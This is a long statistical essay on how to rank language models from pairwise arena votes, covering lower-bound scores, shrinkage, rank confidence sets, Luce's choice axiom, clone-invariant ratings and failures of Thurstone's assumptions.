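Ordinary caution is a weaker reason to use a lower-bound ranking than it seems. By the earlier estimate, the quality of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of about 200 points, so someone who asks a single question faces almost the same risk with either model. The uncertainty about Fable 5.1's strength matters more to heavy users, because it affects all their answers in the same direction and doesn't average out. But a user would have to ask about 1,300 questions before this uncertainty added as much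 risk as the variation between answers, assuming that both models' answers vary equally. Switching costs are also a weak reason. A firm that already uses Opus 4.6 may reasonably want a lead of more than 6 points before it switches, but it should want the same lead from a model with a narrow interval.

### Four ways to order the same beliefs

Gu and Koenker prove that several sensible criteria give the same order when all measurements are equally precise. The September intervals ranged from ±3 to ±11, so the third premise holds and the choice of loss matters. The table shows where four criteria rank the example pair among the ten highest-scoring models, assuming independent Gaussian beliefs about the scores.

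| Order by | Loss that it minimises | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Squared error in the strengths, or regret when picking the top model | 3rd (1504) | 6th (1498) |
| Lower quantile | Error in the published score when overrating costs more per point | 5th (1493) | 4th (1495) |
| Expected rank | Squared error in the ranks | 3rd (3.2) | 6th (5.7) |
| Probability of being best | Chance of putting the wrong model first | 2nd (27%) | 7th (under 0.01%) |

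A model's posterior mean is the average of the belief about its strength after the votes, and with a flat prior it equals the score. The model's expected rank is one plus the sum of every other model's probability of being stronger.

The usual multipliers are extreme when judged by the loss that a lower quantile minimizes. If overrating a model by a point is c times as bad as underrating it by a point, the best score to publish is the one with a 1 in (c + 1) chance that the true strength is lower. The lower limit of a two-sided 95 percent interval corresponds to c = 39, and three sigma to about 740. Herbrich and colleagues did not derive their three-sigma rule from a loss of this kind.

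Ranking by the probability of being best favours models whose strength is uncertain, because a wide range of plausible strengths is more likely to include a very high one. Fable 5 comes first with 51 percent, and Fable 5.1 overtakes Opus 4.6 High, which has 16 percent. Muse Spark 1.2 has a 5 percent chance and Opus 4.7 High only 1 percent, although Opus 4.7 High scored 3 points more. This criterion suits a reader who cares only about finding the strongest model and doesn't mind how weak the chosen model is if the guess is wrong.

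Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, studied how such criteria fill a top list when some items are measured more precisely than others. Ranking by raw estimates puts too many poorly measured items at the top, while ranking by posterior means or expected ranks puts too many well-measured ones there. They propose ranking by r-value instead. For each list length, their method selects the items most likely to belong on the true top list of that length, which maximises the expected overlap between the two lists. An item's r-value is the length of the shortest list that includes it.

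The r-value was tested on free throws from the 2013–14 NBA season, in which 13 of 461 players had perfect records, but half of those had attempted four or fewer. The sports broadcaster ESPN required 125 successful throws to qualify for its ranking, which excluded Ray Allen, who made 105 of 116. Halfway through the season, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts. He ranked 12th by posterior mean and second by r-value, and he finished the season with the best percentage of any qualified player. One player is weak evidence, but simulations based on the full season also favoured the r-value. A lower bound penalises uncertainty more than the posterior mean does, so it would have worsened the posterior mean's tendency to rank good players with few attempts too low.

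Gu and Koenker give an artificial example in which ranking by the wrong criterion misses many of the best items. The task is to find the 5 percent of items whose true value is 5, when all the others are at −1 or 0.5. Ranking items by the probability that they exceed zero finds 39 percent of the top group, while ranking them by the probability that they belong to it finds 69 percent. A modest but precise measurement is good evidence both that an item is above zero and that it isn't exceptional. Opus 4.6 is in much the same position, since its narrow interval makes it a safe choice but leaves almost no chance that it is the best model.

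For a general-purpose leaderboard, expected rank may be the most robust of the four. Shen and Louis (1998) warned in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* that posterior means can rank items poorly even though they are the best estimates under squared error. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2003) found in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* that ranks chosen to minimise squared error perform very well under a broad range of other losses.

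### Shrinking scores towards the average

A flat prior ignores something the site does know, which is how the other models scored. A model that appears far above the rest has probably had some luck. The usual correction, which Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied to schools and hospitals, moves each estimate towards the average of the field:

shrunken score = average + (score − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

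Here τ is the standard deviation of the models' true strengths, and σ is the standard error of the model's score. Estimated from the mid-November board, the average is about 1330 and τ is about 70. With those figures, Fable 5.1's score drops by 1.1 points and Opus 4.6's by 0.1. Fable 5.1's lead shrinks from 6 points to 5, and the chance that it is the stronger model falls from 85 to 80 percent.

One could object that both models belong to an elite group and should shrink towards that group instead. If the group's average were 1480 and its τ only 15, Fable 5.1 would still lead by 3 points. The 95 percent lower limit subtracts 11 points from its score, far more than the correction for luck in a model with about 3,000 votes. (A developer that tests several variants and publishes the best adds a further upward error, which this calculation leaves out.)

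### What theory says about caution with fixed data

Machine-learning researchers have studied almost the same choice under the name of batch policy optimisation, in which a system must pick an option from old records and cannot collect new ones. Many of their methods are pessimistic, meaning that they choose the option with the highest lower bound. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked whether pessimism is provably better. They compared rules that choose the option with the highest value of

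average result + α / √(number of observations).

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral and a positive α makes it optimistic. They proved that, as long as α is not too large in either direction, the worst-case regret of all these rules is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible. They also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem, because any rule that does well on some problems does arbitrarily worse than a rival on others.

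Pessimism does best when the records contain plenty of data on at least one good option, and optimism when they contain plenty on all the bad options, so that whatever remains uncertain is good. Since the second condition is harder to meet, Xiao and colleagues see a case for pessimism when there are many options. If seven out of ten options, chosen at random, are well measured, their regret guarantee for pessimism is better than their guarantee for optimism at least 119 times out of 120. In their simulations with two options, each approach was better half the time.

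That calculation doesn't fit an arena well. It assumes that the poorly measured options have one observation each, whereas Arena requires 1,000 votes. It also assumes that these options are a random selection, but on an arena they are mostly new models, which are often among the strongest. Three of the eight highest scores on the September board had intervals of ±9 or wider. When Xiao and colleagues simulated records with little data on the good options and more on the rest, the optimistic rule did best.

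Choosing the model with the highest lower limit does have one useful guarantee. If every model's true strength lies inside its interval, the chosen model falls short of the truly best model by at most twice the best model's half-width. This is because the chosen model is at least as strong as its own lower limit, which is at least as high as the best model's lower limit, and that limit is at most two half-widths below the best model's true strength. By the same reasoning, the model with the highest score falls short by at most the best model's half-width plus its own.

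If the best model has an interval of ±4, the model with the highest lower bound is at most 8 points worse. Ranking by score alone could put a newcomer first that has the minimum 1,000 votes and an interval of ±21. That newcomer could be as much as 25 points worse than the best model, in which case voters would prefer the best model 53.6 percent of the time. Arena users who choose by lower bound can avoid a loss of about this size at most.

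### Why the next test calls for optimism

When a site decides which models should meet next, the data isn't fixed, because each choice produces new votes. Giving extra battles to a mediocre model is a mistake that the new votes correct by lowering the model's upper limit, but if the site neglects a strong model because its lower limit is low, it collects no votes that could correct the error.

Fable 5.1 had the highest 95 percent upper limit on the September board, 1515, compared with 1501 for Opus 4.6. It was also more useful to test, because another 3,000 votes would narrow its interval from about ±11 to ±8, but Opus 4.6's by less than a tenth of a point. A company that can try both models for a week and switch back is in the same position as the site, and has good reason to start with Fable 5.1, the newer model.

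### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Two models can have distinguishable scores even if their intervals overlap, though readers often assume that overlap means a tie. In September, Muse Spark 1.1 had 1492 ± 5 and GLM 5.3 Max had 1482 ± 7, so their intervals overlapped between 1487 and 1489. But the difference was 10 ± 8.6, which excludes zero. For independent errors, the half-width of the difference is √(5² + 7²) ≈ 8.6. The overlap check uses 5 + 7 = 12, which is too wide because independent errors are rarely both as large as possible and in opposite directions. Scores from one Bradley-Terry fit share opponents, so their errors are not fully independent, and an exact test needs the covariance between them.

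Overlapping rank spreads are an even weaker sign of a tie, although Arena defines ties that way. In September, Fable 5's spread ran from 1 to at least 6 and Opus 4.6's ran from 2 to at least 10, so the two count as tied under Arena's definition. Yet their score intervals did not overlap, and their scores differed by 9 points, three times the standard error of the difference.

### Ranks as sets

Mogstad and colleagues calculate the uncertainty about ranks directly from differences between models' scores. To find one model's possible ranks, their method computes an interval for the difference between its score and every other model's, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true differences at once 95 percent of the time. It then counts the models that are clearly better and clearly worse, and turns the counts into a best and a worst rank, as Arena's rank spread does.

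A similar calculation gives the set of models that could be the best. If the ten highest-scoring models in September were the whole field, a model would stay in the set unless another outscored it by more than about 2.5 standard errors of their difference. Six models would stay, including Fable 5.1 and, narrowly, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 1494 ± 9. Opus 4.6 would drop out despite its higher score of 1498. This method doesn't exclude any model for having few votes.

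These sets become less informative as more items are ranked, because more comparisons have to hold at once. With 427 models and a simple correction for their number, the threshold would be about 3.7 standard errors, and Opus 4.6 would return to the set. Mogstad and colleagues found the same in their neighbourhood data. The ranges of possible ranks were narrow for the 50 most populous American commuting zones, but much less informative for all zones or for smaller areas.

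They also warn against the popular shortcut of resampling the data many times and recording the range of ranks that each item gets. When several items are nearly equal, the true rank often lies outside that range, and with exact ties the chance that the range contains the true rank tends to zero as the number of items grows. The WMT translation contests built their clusters by resampling ranks in this way. The free software package *csranks* (2024) implements the difference-based method. For data in which each person chooses one option from a list, such as a poll on political parties, *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) provides versions whose guarantees also hold for small samples.

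A site could publish tiers, which are easier to read than a separate set for each model, but tiers can't always represent the votes accurately. The September votes separated Fable 5 from Opus 4.6 but did not separate Fable 5.1 from either. Putting all three in one tier would hide the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, while any boundary between them would imply a difference that the votes don't support.

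### Ranks for a particular kind of prompt

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) applied the difference-based method to about 140,000 Arena votes. They let each model's strength depend on tags that describe the prompt, such as "code" or "creativity", and computed the possible ranks of ten models for each tag.

Many of the rank ranges were wide. On problem-solving prompts, DeepSeek-R1 came first, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 8. Other differences were clear and much larger than a lower-bound penalty would correct. For a mix of tags typical of complex coding, Qwen-Max ranked second, with a range of 1 to 3, and Grok-4 ranked last, with no other rank possible. For creative prompts, Grok-4 ranked first, again with no other rank possible, and Qwen-Max ranked ninth.

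Some of these certainties deserve caution because the statistical model adds up a separate effect for each tag. Real prompts usually have several tags, so a rank for prompts with a single tag is partly an extrapolation. The confidence level for single-tag ranges also applies to each range separately, not to all of them together. With ten models and ten tags, about five of the hundred ranges could miss the true value.

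In a separate analysis of five older models, Avelar Menendez and colleagues let strength vary with prompt length. GPT-4-1106 was clearly first for prompts of up to about 240 tokens. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could have held any rank from 1 to 5. In such cases, they suggest that users choose by cost, speed or robustness instead.

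## Luce's choice axiom and what its absence changes

A site that borrows TrueSkill's lower-bound rule might also borrow its Gaussian model of performance. It would then give up Luce's choice axiom, a consistency rule that holds in the Bradley-Terry model but not in TrueSkill's. The change is too small to notice in votes between closely matched AI models. The axiom matters more when people choose among three or more options, where it has a well-known fault that switching to a Gaussian model doesn't fix by itself.

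### The axiom and the ratio rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Take a set of options T, a smaller set S drawn from it, and an option x in S. If every option has some chance of winning, the axiom requires that

chance of choosing x from T = chance of choosing x from S × chance that the choice from T lies in S.

Suppose users who see answers from four AI models pick A 40 percent of the time, B 30 percent, C 20 percent and D 10 percent. They pick A or B 70 percent of the time. Under Luce's choice axiom, if the site shows only A and B, users should pick A in 40/70 of cases, or about 57 percent. The odds between A and B are 4 to 3 whether or not C and D are also shown.

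Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number v such that

chance of choosing x from S = v(x) / (sum of v over all the options in S).

This is the ratio rule, and it determines the numbers up to a common multiplier. With two options, it is the Bradley-Terry formula. It extends to full rankings if a judge picks the best option by the ratio rule, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model, and Fang and colleagues describe Luce's axiom as its defining property.

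### How win rates combine along a chain

Arena's voters only ever compare two answers, so their votes can test the axiom only through its consequences for pairs. The main one is that odds multiply along a chain:

odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C).

If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Under Luce's choice axiom, A should then beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time.

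In a Gaussian model where all performances have the same variance, the normal scores of win rates add instead. The normal score of a win rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, which is 0.6745 for 75 percent. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, the normal score for A against C is 1.349, which corresponds to a win rate of 91.1 percent.

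| A over B, and B over C | A over C, Bradley-Terry | A over C, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The two models differ fairly widely on how often upsets happen, though this is hard to see in the last row. Bradley-Terry predicts that C will beat A once in 82 votes, and the Gaussian model predicts once in 193.

Such lopsided pairs don't occur near the top of a leaderboard. On the mid-November 2026 text board, the first and hundredth models were 87 points apart. If a third model sat exactly halfway between them, Bradley-Terry would predict from its win rates against each that the leader beats the hundredth model 62.27 percent of the time, and the Gaussian model would predict 62.30 percent. Even with exact win rates for the halfway model, it would take about six million votes between the first and hundredth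 models to tell these predictions apart, and the whole board had about nine million votes.

Luce's own book already has a table showing that the two models make nearly identical predictions for pairs. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a third model, in which each option has a threshold that the chooser's level of excitation must exceed. If A is chosen over B 75 percent of the time, and B over C 75 percent of the time, this model predicts that A will be chosen over C 87.5 percent of the time. Yet all three models fitted Dawkins's extensive data on pairwise choices very well.

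In *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990), the statistician Hal Stern connected the Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models through a game in which two players score points at random, each at a steady rate, and the first to reach r points wins. If r is 1, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows it approaches the Gaussian one. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, the model with r = 2 predicts that A beats C 90.5 percent of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reports that the fitted Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models are usually very similar in practice, citing Stern's next paper on the subject, *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), and earlier work.

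Votes between models of very different strength could in principle show which curve fits better. If the 75 percent win rates of A over B and B over C were known exactly, about 2,700 votes between A and C would be enough to distinguish 90.0 from 91.1 percent. But a one-point difference could just as easily come from a change in the mix of users or prompts, so a better fit for one curve would be weak evidence about how answer quality varies.

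A more important limitation of both models is that they assume strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Neither model can therefore represent rock-paper-scissors cycles, so a site whose votes contain them would gain nothing by switching to the Gaussian model.

### Which kinds of noise satisfy the axiom

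Luce's axiom concerns only observable choices. A Thurstone model explains those choices by giving each option a hidden performance, which is its strength plus random noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, worked out when the two agree. In Yellott's models, the chooser takes the option with the highest performance, and each option's noise comes independently from the same distribution. The difference between two noise terms must have a continuous distribution that covers the whole number line.

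Yellott considered experiments that measure the choice probabilities for every subset of at least three options. For these, a model satisfies the axiom if and only if

chance that the noise is below x = exp(−e^(−(ax + b))), with a > 0.

This is the double exponential or Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had already shown that Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom, and Yellott showed that no other noise does.

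The theorem needs choices among three options. With pairs alone, a model satisfies the axiom whenever the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic curve, and Gumbel noise is not the only kind that produces one. The formula for the known alternative fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that no one would be tempted to build a theory on it. But because an alternative exists, even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit to arena votes would not prove that answer quality has Gumbel noise.

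The Gaussian model is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent random quantities is Gaussian, both quantities must be Gaussian too. So no other model with independent noise can reproduce all the Gaussian model's predictions for pairs. This also means the Gaussian model breaks the axiom even when the data contain only pairs, as the 91.1 percent in the table illustrates.

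*Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models* (Guiver and Snelson, 2009) is the usual citation for TrueSkill's failure to satisfy the axiom. Guiver and Snelson mention the failure in a single sentence, where they also say that TrueSkill has had much success in a large commercial service. They don't present the failure as a practical problem.

Guiver and Snelson's own experiment is more relevant to lower-bound scores, because it shows that a rating method can satisfy the axiom and still account for small samples. They used the Plackett-Luce model to rank 83 drivers from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. The maximum likelihood fit put Jones and Pruett first and second, although each had entered only one of the 36 races. When Guiver and Snelson added a prior, both drivers dropped to the middle of the ranking with wide uncertainty, and the top two places went to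 drivers who had entered every race. This ranking used the mean of each driver's posterior skill distribution, without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

### Copies of every option

Yellott also found a weaker condition that leads to the same conclusion. If someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among ten of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this.

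In a Gaussian model, duplicating every option makes the strongest one more likely to be chosen. Suppose A beats B 75 percent of the time. If each gives two independent performances and the chooser takes the best of the four, that performance is A's about 79 percent of the time. With ten performances each, A's share rises to about 88 percent. The best of ten Gaussian draws varies less than a single draw, so the same difference in strength matters more. In a Gumbel model, A's share stays at 75 percent, because the best of ten draws is higher on average but varies exactly as much as one draw.

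This doesn't make Gumbel noise the better choice for AI models. Yellott's condition is plausible for drinks because ten identical cups of coffee are equally good. But the calculation gives each cup its own independent noise, which fits ten fresh answers from a language model better than ten identical cups of coffee. With fresh answers, there is no obvious reason a stronger model should not gain from more attempts. Arena's battles show only one answer from each model, so its votes can't be used to test whether it does.

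### A model, its near-copy and a rival

The best-known objection to the axiom involves duplicating only one of the options. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960, using recordings of classical music, and later writers retold it with buses. A traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Since the traveller doesn't care about colour, the car should keep its 50 percent chance and the two buses should split the rest. But the ratio rule requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so it gives each of the three options a one-third chance.

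The same problem would arise on a site that showed three answers at once. If the three models are A, a near-copy of A, and a different model B, all equally strong, the ratio rule gives each a third of the votes. B's share therefore falls from a half to a third only because a developer released a near-copy of A.

A Gaussian model with independent performances also gives one third each, because the three AI models have the same strength and the same kind of noise. TrueSkill treats performances as independent, so it has the same problem even though it violates the axiom.

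What separates the near-copy from B is that its answers tend to be good or bad on the same prompts as A's. If the performances of A and its near-copy have a correlation of ρ, and B's performance is independent of both, B's share in the Gaussian model is

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

| Correlation between A and its near-copy | A | Near-copy | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
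| 0.5 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 44.9% |
| 1 (ties split evenly) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Only uneven correlation can have this effect. Yellott shows that if all the Gaussian performances are equally correlated, the choice probabilities are the same as with no correlation, because a shift shared by all the performances does not change which is highest.

Pairwise votes would not reveal the difference between the rows of this table, because the three models are equally strong and every pair splits 50 to 50 at any correlation below 1. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) adds correlations between models to a rating method for Chatbot Arena votes. Many different sets of correlations fit the votes equally well, so the paper's conclusions come from measures of dissimilarity between models, which are the same for all of these sets.

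### What near-copies do to scores from pairs

Voters in an arena compare only two answers at a time, so a near-copy of A cannot take votes from A the way the blue bus takes passengers from the red one. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, adding a copy of A has no systematic effect on any other model's score or on A's. The copy gets the same score as A, and the odds between A and B still depend only on the strengths of A and B. However, the copy takes a place on the leaderboard, so every model below it moves down by one.

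The scores themselves shift when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In the earlier example, three models form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, with each winning 70 percent of its votes against the model it beats. Their scores are equal when all pairs meet equally often. Now suppose the developer of scissors releases an identical second version, and all six pairs again meet equally often. Rock now has two easy opponents, and paper has two hard ones. The best-fitting scores put rock 35 points above the two scissors models and paper 35 points below them. Rock therefore leads paper by 70 points, even though paper still beats rock 70 percent of the time. With a third scissors model, the lead grows to about 113 points.

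Arena's weighting doesn't prevent this, because it counts every pair equally and so treats each copy as a full extra opponent. A lower-bound score wouldn't prevent it either, because with equal numbers of votes the four models have almost the same standard error.

Closely related entries are common on the real board. In early September 2026, four of the ten highest scores on the text board belonged to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, each listed with and without the "High" reasoning setting. The effect of such entries on other models' scores depends on how far the votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model, and could be small.

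### Ratings that ignore copies

A clone-invariant rating gives an exact copy the same rating as the original and leaves all other ratings unchanged. Earlier methods with this property, such as Nash averaging, worked only for contests between two sides with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the property to games with any number of players and any mix of interests.

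The game used for language models has three players. Two each choose a model, and the third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's lead over the other model on that task, and the task player earns the size of the lead, whichever model is ahead. The task player therefore prefers tasks with a large gap between the two models.

The method looks for an equilibrium, here a probability distribution over the three choices such that no player expects to gain by switching to any fixed choice. A model's deviation rating is what a player would expect to gain by always choosing that model instead of following the equilibrium. The rating cannot be above zero, and a lower rating means the player would expect to lose more by switching to that model.

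A game can have many equilibria, so the algorithm minimizes the largest of these expected gains, fixes the ratings that reach this minimum, and repeats for the rest. A copied model adds only a condition the original already imposes, so it doesn't change the result. In the rock-paper-scissors example, all four models would get the same rating.

Marris and colleagues tried the method on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. Elo gave almost the same ratings as simple averages. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first place. Each had its own strengths, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. If one model had been at least as good as the others on every task, no other model could have rated higher. The tie is informative for a reader with varied needs, but someone who mainly wants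 code would learn more from the coding scores.

The method could not use Chatbot Arena's votes because it needs results for every model on every task, and an arena vote compares only two models on one prompt. Filling the gaps with human votes would be impractical, because comparing all pairs of 427 models once on each of 500 prompts would take about 45 million votes, roughly five times as many as Arena had in November 2026.

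Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, filled the table with an AI judge's ratings instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the answers of 17 models on 500 prompts, giving eight ratings for each pair of models on each prompt. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. It had been the top model, but its Elo rank fell sharply once they had added 250 copies. It stayed first in both versions of their equilibrium rating even with 500 copies. The experiment shows how differently the two kinds of rating respond to repeated prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's first place is weak evidence that it was the best model, because it was judging its own answers along with the other models'.

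The guarantee covers only exact copies. Near-copies of prompts did change the equilibrium ratings, though Liu and colleagues report that the change was gradual. This limits how well the method could handle related models or reworded prompts, which are more common on an arena than exact duplicates. The ratings also depend heavily on a small subset of prompts that separate the strongest models, so a few unrepresentative human votes on those prompts could affect the ratings far more than they would affect an average over all prompts.

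Liu and colleagues also argue that ranking models by average performance influences which models developers build. In their simulation, developers kept adding models that would top the Elo ratings, and the models increasingly specialised in whichever skills the prompts tested most. When developers aimed for the top equilibrium rating instead, successive models improved on different skills.

Whether a rating should ignore repeated prompts depends on why people repeat them. It should clearly ignore the copies if one developer submits the same prompt 250 times because it favors their model. But when 250 people independently ask for help with the same kind of spreadsheet formula, the repetition shows what users need, and a clone-invariant rating discards that information. Many voting rules ignore duplicate candidates, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, ignoring duplicate votes goes against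 the spirit of voting theory. An arena could similarly discount near-copies of models while counting each person's prompt, although it would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as copies.

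## Where Thurstone's assumptions fail for model answers

TrueSkill's Gaussian model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who set out five cases of a "law of comparative judgement" in 1927. The two-player form of TrueSkill matches the simplest, Case V. Applied to an arena, Case V makes five assumptions: that a single number describes how good an answer is, that the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, that the curve is equally wide for every model, that two models' answers to the same prompt are good or bad independently of each other, and that all voters judge by the same standard.

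Language models and their users violate all five assumptions to some degree. Some violations barely affect a leaderboard, but others can put the wrong model first no matter how many votes are collected. A lower-bound score doesn't fix any of them, because it corrects only for having too few votes.

### A model that usually wins and sometimes fails

Suppose someone could grade answers from 0 to 10. Model A scores 5 on every prompt. Model B scores 8 on 60 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 4.8. If voters always pick the better answer, B wins 60 percent of the votes and ranks above A despite its lower average, because its 3-point wins count the same as its 5-point losses.

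Thurstone assumed that each model's scores follow a bell curve. Bell curves are symmetric, so the model with the higher average also wins more than half the votes. But most of model B's scores are a little above model A's and the rest are far below, so B can win most of the votes despite having a lower average.

If B wins 60 percent of votes against another model, it is about 70 points ahead on Arena's scale. After 100 votes between the two, the three-sigma lower limit of B's lead is −36 points. After 10,000 votes it is +60. The extra votes make it almost certain that B wins more often, but B still loses 40 percent of the time. A lower-bound score subtracts a multiple of σ, the uncertainty in the estimate of a model's strength, so it doesn't penalize a model for unreliable answers.

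The better choice depends on how someone uses the models. A firm that sends out answers unchecked should prefer A if a score of 0 does serious damage. A user who can recognise a failed answer could ask B first and use A when B fails, which would give an average score of 6.8, higher than either model alone.

To penalise unreliability, a site would have to estimate how much each model's answers vary. With graded scores, like those the WMT translation contests adopted in 2017, A would rank ahead, and the site could also see that B's scores have a standard deviation of 3.9. Pairwise votes contain much less of this information. Votes for "both are bad" are some evidence of failures, but only on prompts where the opponent failed too. TrueSkill cannot estimate this variation because it assumes the same performance spread β for every model, and the Bradley-Terry model has no separate spread for each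 model either.

### When one model is more erratic than the others

Even if the quality of every model's answers follows a bell curve, the curves may differ in width. If typical opponents' answers have an average quality of 0 and a spread of 1, a steady model with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 1 beats them 63.8 percent of the time. An erratic model with a higher average of 0.6 but a spread of 3 beats them only 57.5 percent of the time, because the greater variation in its answers brings its chance of winning closer to 50 percent.

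If a steady model and an erratic model both mostly meet typical opponents, a Bradley-Terry fit puts the steady model about 46 points ahead, even though the erratic model has the higher average and would win 51.3 percent of direct votes between them. Below the middle of the leaderboard, erratic answers instead help a weak model by raising its win rate towards 50 percent.

In principle, votes can reveal this kind of variation, because an erratic model's win rates stay unusually close to 50% against both strong and weak opponents. Votes reveal much less about a model like B, whose failures make its scores lopsided.

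### Answers that succeed on the same prompts

Two models trained on similar data will tend to do well on the same prompts. Suppose one model is better by 0.2 on average and both have a spread of 1. If their answers vary independently, the better model wins

Φ(0.2 / √2) = 55.6 percent

of the votes. If their qualities have a correlation of ρ, the spread of the difference falls from √2 to √(2 − 2ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the better model wins

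Φ(0.2 / √0.2) = 67.3 percent.

On Arena's scale, the first win rate corresponds to a lead of 39 points and the second to 125, although the gap in average quality is the same. When the quality of the two models' answers is correlated, much of the random variation cancels out, so the slightly better model wins more often.

If every pair of models had the same correlation, the scale would stretch and the order would stay the same. But related models are likely to be more correlated with each other than with the rest of the leaderboard. That can change the order even if voters never choose among three models, where near-copies would split the vote.

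For example, suppose models X and Y come from the same developer, with X better by 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 between them. A rival, Z, is worse than Y by 0.05, and its answers vary independently of both. Y beats Z in 51.4 percent of their votes. But if all three pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts Y about 18 points below Z. This is because Y loses 67 percent of its votes against X while Z loses 57 percent, and the fit treats these results as equally good evidence of general strength. A Gaussian fit that assumes independent answers also puts Z above Y. Collecting more votes would not correct this order, but would make it look more certain.

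Correlation should also produce more ties. With the draw margin that fits Arena's tie rate of about a quarter, two equally strong models with a correlation of 0.9 would tie in about 69 percent of votes.

### What the Arena votes support

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues tested these assumptions on 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 129 models, collected up to September 2024. They started with the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, counting a tie as half a win, then gave each model its own spread, and finally allowed the models' performances to correlate. To limit the number of parameters, they described the correlations with three shared factors instead of estimating a separate correlation for every pair.

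Each error below is the typical difference between a pair's predicted and actual wins, with more weight on pairs that met often. For the held-out figures, the researchers fitted each version to 90 percent of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Version of the Bradley-Terry fit | Parameters | Error on all the data, after fitting to it | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths only | 129 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
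| With a separate spread for each model | 258 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| With separate spreads and correlations | 645 | 17.4 | 27.1 |

The most flexible version fits the votes far better but predicts new ones hardly any better. When the held-out predictions are scored on their probabilities, it did slightly worse than the plain fit. So the Arena data give little reason to expect that dropping the equal-spread assumption would improve predictions, and only weak evidence that modelling correlations helps. Modelling correlations changed the rankings more than the treatment of ties did, but mostly lower down, and the top models stayed in much the same order in every version.

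The assumptions fail more clearly for ties. Ameli and colleagues tried two older extensions of Bradley-Terry that predict ties, each with a single tie parameter for the whole leaderboard. One of them, the Rao-Kupper model, uses a threshold much like TrueSkill's draw margin and had an overall error of 52.8 on held-out votes. With ten tie parameters per model, the error fell to 32.7, but with twenty it rose to 53.0 because the fit had started to follow noise.

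Some AI models therefore tie more often than a single draw margin predicts, which is a problem for TrueSkill too. The paper also reports that its tie model cut errors by two orders of magnitude, but it measured those errors on the same votes used to fit the tie model. Matching those votes is much easier than predicting new ones when each AI model has up to twenty tie parameters of its own.

### Three dice that beat one another

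Giving each model a single strength also implies a consistent order, which even simple random scores can violate. For example, three dice could have the equally likely faces 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible combinations.

If these dice were AI models, each would lead the next by 39 points in direct votes, in a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, yet all three would get the same Bradley-Terry score. The equal scores fairly summarize their averages but are of little use to someone with a particular need. The third die always scores at least 3, the second scores at least 6 twice as often as either of the others, and only the first can score 9.

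The dice form a cycle even though each roll is a single number. Model answers differ in accuracy, length, tone and other qualities, so cycles can arise in more ways. One model might beat a second because it is more accurate, but lose to a third that is less accurate and easier to read.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for cycles in a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. If Bradley-Terry is right, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, and the same holds for longer loops. Xing dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split the log-odds into the part that a set of scores could reproduce and a cyclic remainder.

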